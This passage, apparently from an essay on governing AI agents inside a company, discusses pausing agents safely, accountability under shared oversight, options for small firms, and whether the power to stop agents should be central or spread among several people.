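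Some pauses can do much more harm than the average one. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two databases, and pausing an agent that blocks fraud lets the fraud through. Before starting agents like these, the company should decide at what point they can safely stop and who will do their work during a pause. The Singapore Consensus report recommends milder steps, such as slowing an agent down or isolating it, so that an overseer has options besides doing nothing and shutting it off.

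It may also be harder to know whom to blame when six people share authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal accountability as strained when one person oversees one agent, and more so when several people answer for many. Logs can record who approved each action, but not who was supposed to notice a problem. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) argues that no technical design can create accountability that the organisation hasn't assigned.

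The company could name one person to answer for each agent, as Wikipedia does with bot operators, and one overseer to answer for the current shift. Both would remain responsible even though others could intervene. This is an argument from analogy, and the arrangement could still fail if the named person has no time for the job.

Sharing approval could do more direct harm if each approver relies on the other to catch problems, as moderators sometimes do with difficult reports. If an overseer working alone catches 90% of harmful requests, two approvers do better only if each still catches more than about 68%, even if their mistakes are independent. The company can use the planted requests to test this too, and should drop the rule if pairs do worse than individuals.

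Small firms are a more serious difficulty because many have only one person who could oversee an agent. That person could wait a day before approving a deletion, which may catch a hasty mistake but is a poor substitute for a second person's opinion. A second AI model from a different developer might catch other mistakes, but both models could still miss the same problems.

A small firm is probably safer if it gives its agents no irreversible powers. The owner can make payments personally and keep a backup in an account that no agent can reach. PocketOS could have kept a copy of its database that way without hiring an overseer. A firm whose business depends on agents that send money or messages without supervision cannot withhold those powers, and may need to pay an outside reviewer.

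### The case for central control

A company could instead give one capable person every power. That person could change a rule in minutes, apply it consistently and answer for the result. They might also spot an attack that affects agents in several departments, which an overseer looking at one department's requests could miss. And if six people can stop agents, an attacker could hijack any of six accounts to bring the company to a halt.

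These are real advantages, and no study has compared the two arrangements for AI agents. Many Twitch channels and open-source projects seem to work well under one person. A good head might do better than the six overseers, who have to find a second approver and wait for the panel.

Central rules don't require one person to be in charge, however. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking each agent's request against one central policy, and software can do that no matter who writes the policy. The design for 200 agents already has central rules, because one panel sets the permissions for all of them. It spreads out the power to stop agents, and doing so is most useful when the person in charge is asleep, mistaken or dishonest.

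*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes that each team supervise its own agents within limits set by the company. It argues that the variety of things agents can do grows with their number while a person's capacity doesn't, so a central team becomes a bottleneck. Local overseers would also understand the work better, as moderators do in their own communities, but they would be under the same deadline pressure as the rest of their department.

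The choice depends partly on which failure a company fears more. If its agents mostly draft documents, slow decisions may be the bigger problem, and one head with a deputy is probably enough. If they can move customers' money, a bad or compromised head could do far more damage than a slow panel. The company could also let one head run the daily work while the panel controls permissions, accounts and team membership.
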